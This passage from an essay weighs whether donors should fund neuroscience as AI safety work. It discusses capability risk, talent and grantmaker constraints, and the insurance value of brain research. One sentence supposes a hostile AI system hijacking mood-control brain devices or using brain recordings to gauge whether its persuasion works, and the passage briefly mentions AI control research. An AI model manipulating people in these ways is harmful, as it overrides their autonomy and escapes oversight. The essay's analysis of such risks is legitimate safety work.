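Brain research might also help companies build more powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. For example, simple models of how neurons fire partly inspired deep learning. *Cause Area* accepts that knowledge of the brain could help aligned systems more than others, but doubts that anyone could be confident of this in advance.

The risk of harm can make a project's value negative, whereas lateness can only reduce it to zero. If a project has a 5% chance of helping AI safety, a 1% chance of doing equally great harm reduces its expected value by a fifth. If the chance of harm is 6%, the project does more harm than good on average. Neglectedness then makes funding it worse, because each extra dollar has a larger effect.

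One defence of funding neuroscience for AI safety is that general neuroscience would uncover the same dangerous ideas anyway. This defence works only if other neuroscientists are more likely to find what makes AI powerful than what makes it safe, because a donor who discounts the harm for this reason should also discount any benefits that general neuroscience would produce anyway. The condition is plausible for safety questions that almost nobody else is asking, such as how social instincts could shape an AI system's motives.

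Choosing the research subject carefully is more reliable. In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem does what AI companies most want to improve, while the steering subsystem shapes what a person wants. Mapping the hypothalamus should therefore carry less risk than working out how the cortex learns so much from so little data, or than Astera's search for more efficient, brain-inspired AI. No subject is entirely safe, because better reward signals could also make an AI system more useful. But research on existing AI systems has the same problem, since training with human feedback has also made them more useful.

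Neurotechnology that changes brain activity brings a separate danger, which is that a hostile AI system might take over devices people use to control their moods or impulses. Devices that only record brain activity would avoid most of this risk, though such a system could still use them to see whether its attempts at persuasion were working.

### Whose time the work takes

AI safety may lack people more than it lacks money. Coefficient Giving says that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them. When a new project hires an experienced alignment researcher, another project may lose one, and that loss doesn't appear in the new project's budget.

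Funding neuroscience mostly avoids drawing people away from other AI safety work. *Cause Area* points out that neurotechnology relies on neurobiologists, biomedical engineers and medical device experts, few of whom would otherwise work on AI safety. A safety donor who pays a mouse laboratory therefore adds people to the field. The advantage is smaller for theorists like Byrnes, who already work on AI alignment, and for neuroscientists who could study artificial networks instead. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Funding a neuroscientist to stay in brain research could keep her from switching to work where she would do more good.

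Funders are also short of staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, so committing $1 billion a year works out at about $23 million per person. At that rate, a $300,000 neuroscience grant that needs weeks of specialist advice is a poor use of a grantmaker's time. Small projects may therefore go unfunded even when they would be worth the money. A donor could avoid this problem by making one larger grant to a programme with its own neuroscience reviewers.

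### Insurance against the failure of current methods

Even a project with poor odds can be valuable if it would succeed where everything else fails. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI will resemble today's systems and a 30% chance that it will have a brain-like design. Existing safety research would have a 70% chance of succeeding with today's designs but only a 30% chance with a brain-like one. A donor can fund one more project, aimed at either design, with a 5% chance of working. The new project matters only if the existing research fails.

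- For today's designs, the project raises the overall chance of success by 70% × 30% × 5%, or about 1 percentage point.
- For brain-like designs, it raises the chance by 30% × 70% × 5%, which is the same amount.

In this example, the neuroscience project is as valuable as the alternative, even though the future it prepares for is less than half as likely. It would be less valuable if the existing research also worked on brain-like systems.

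Timing strengthens the case for neuroscience as insurance. If larger versions of current designs don't lead to AGI, developers will probably need more time to find another design, so neuroscience would have the most time when it matters most. With equal weight on the two forecasts, a ten-year project has a 49% chance of finishing in time. Multiplying this by the 30% chance of a brain-like design gives about a 15% chance that the project is both relevant and in time. But if brain-like AGI would come only on the slow schedule, the chance of finishing in time is 83%, which raises the combined chance to 25%. A sudden success by a programme like Astera's would be an exception, because it could produce brain-like AGI before anyone had studied how to make it safe.

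Neuroscience also competes with other kinds of insurance. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if alignment fails. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Control can protect people from systems that companies are building now, whereas most brain research would help only if AGI came later or took a different form.
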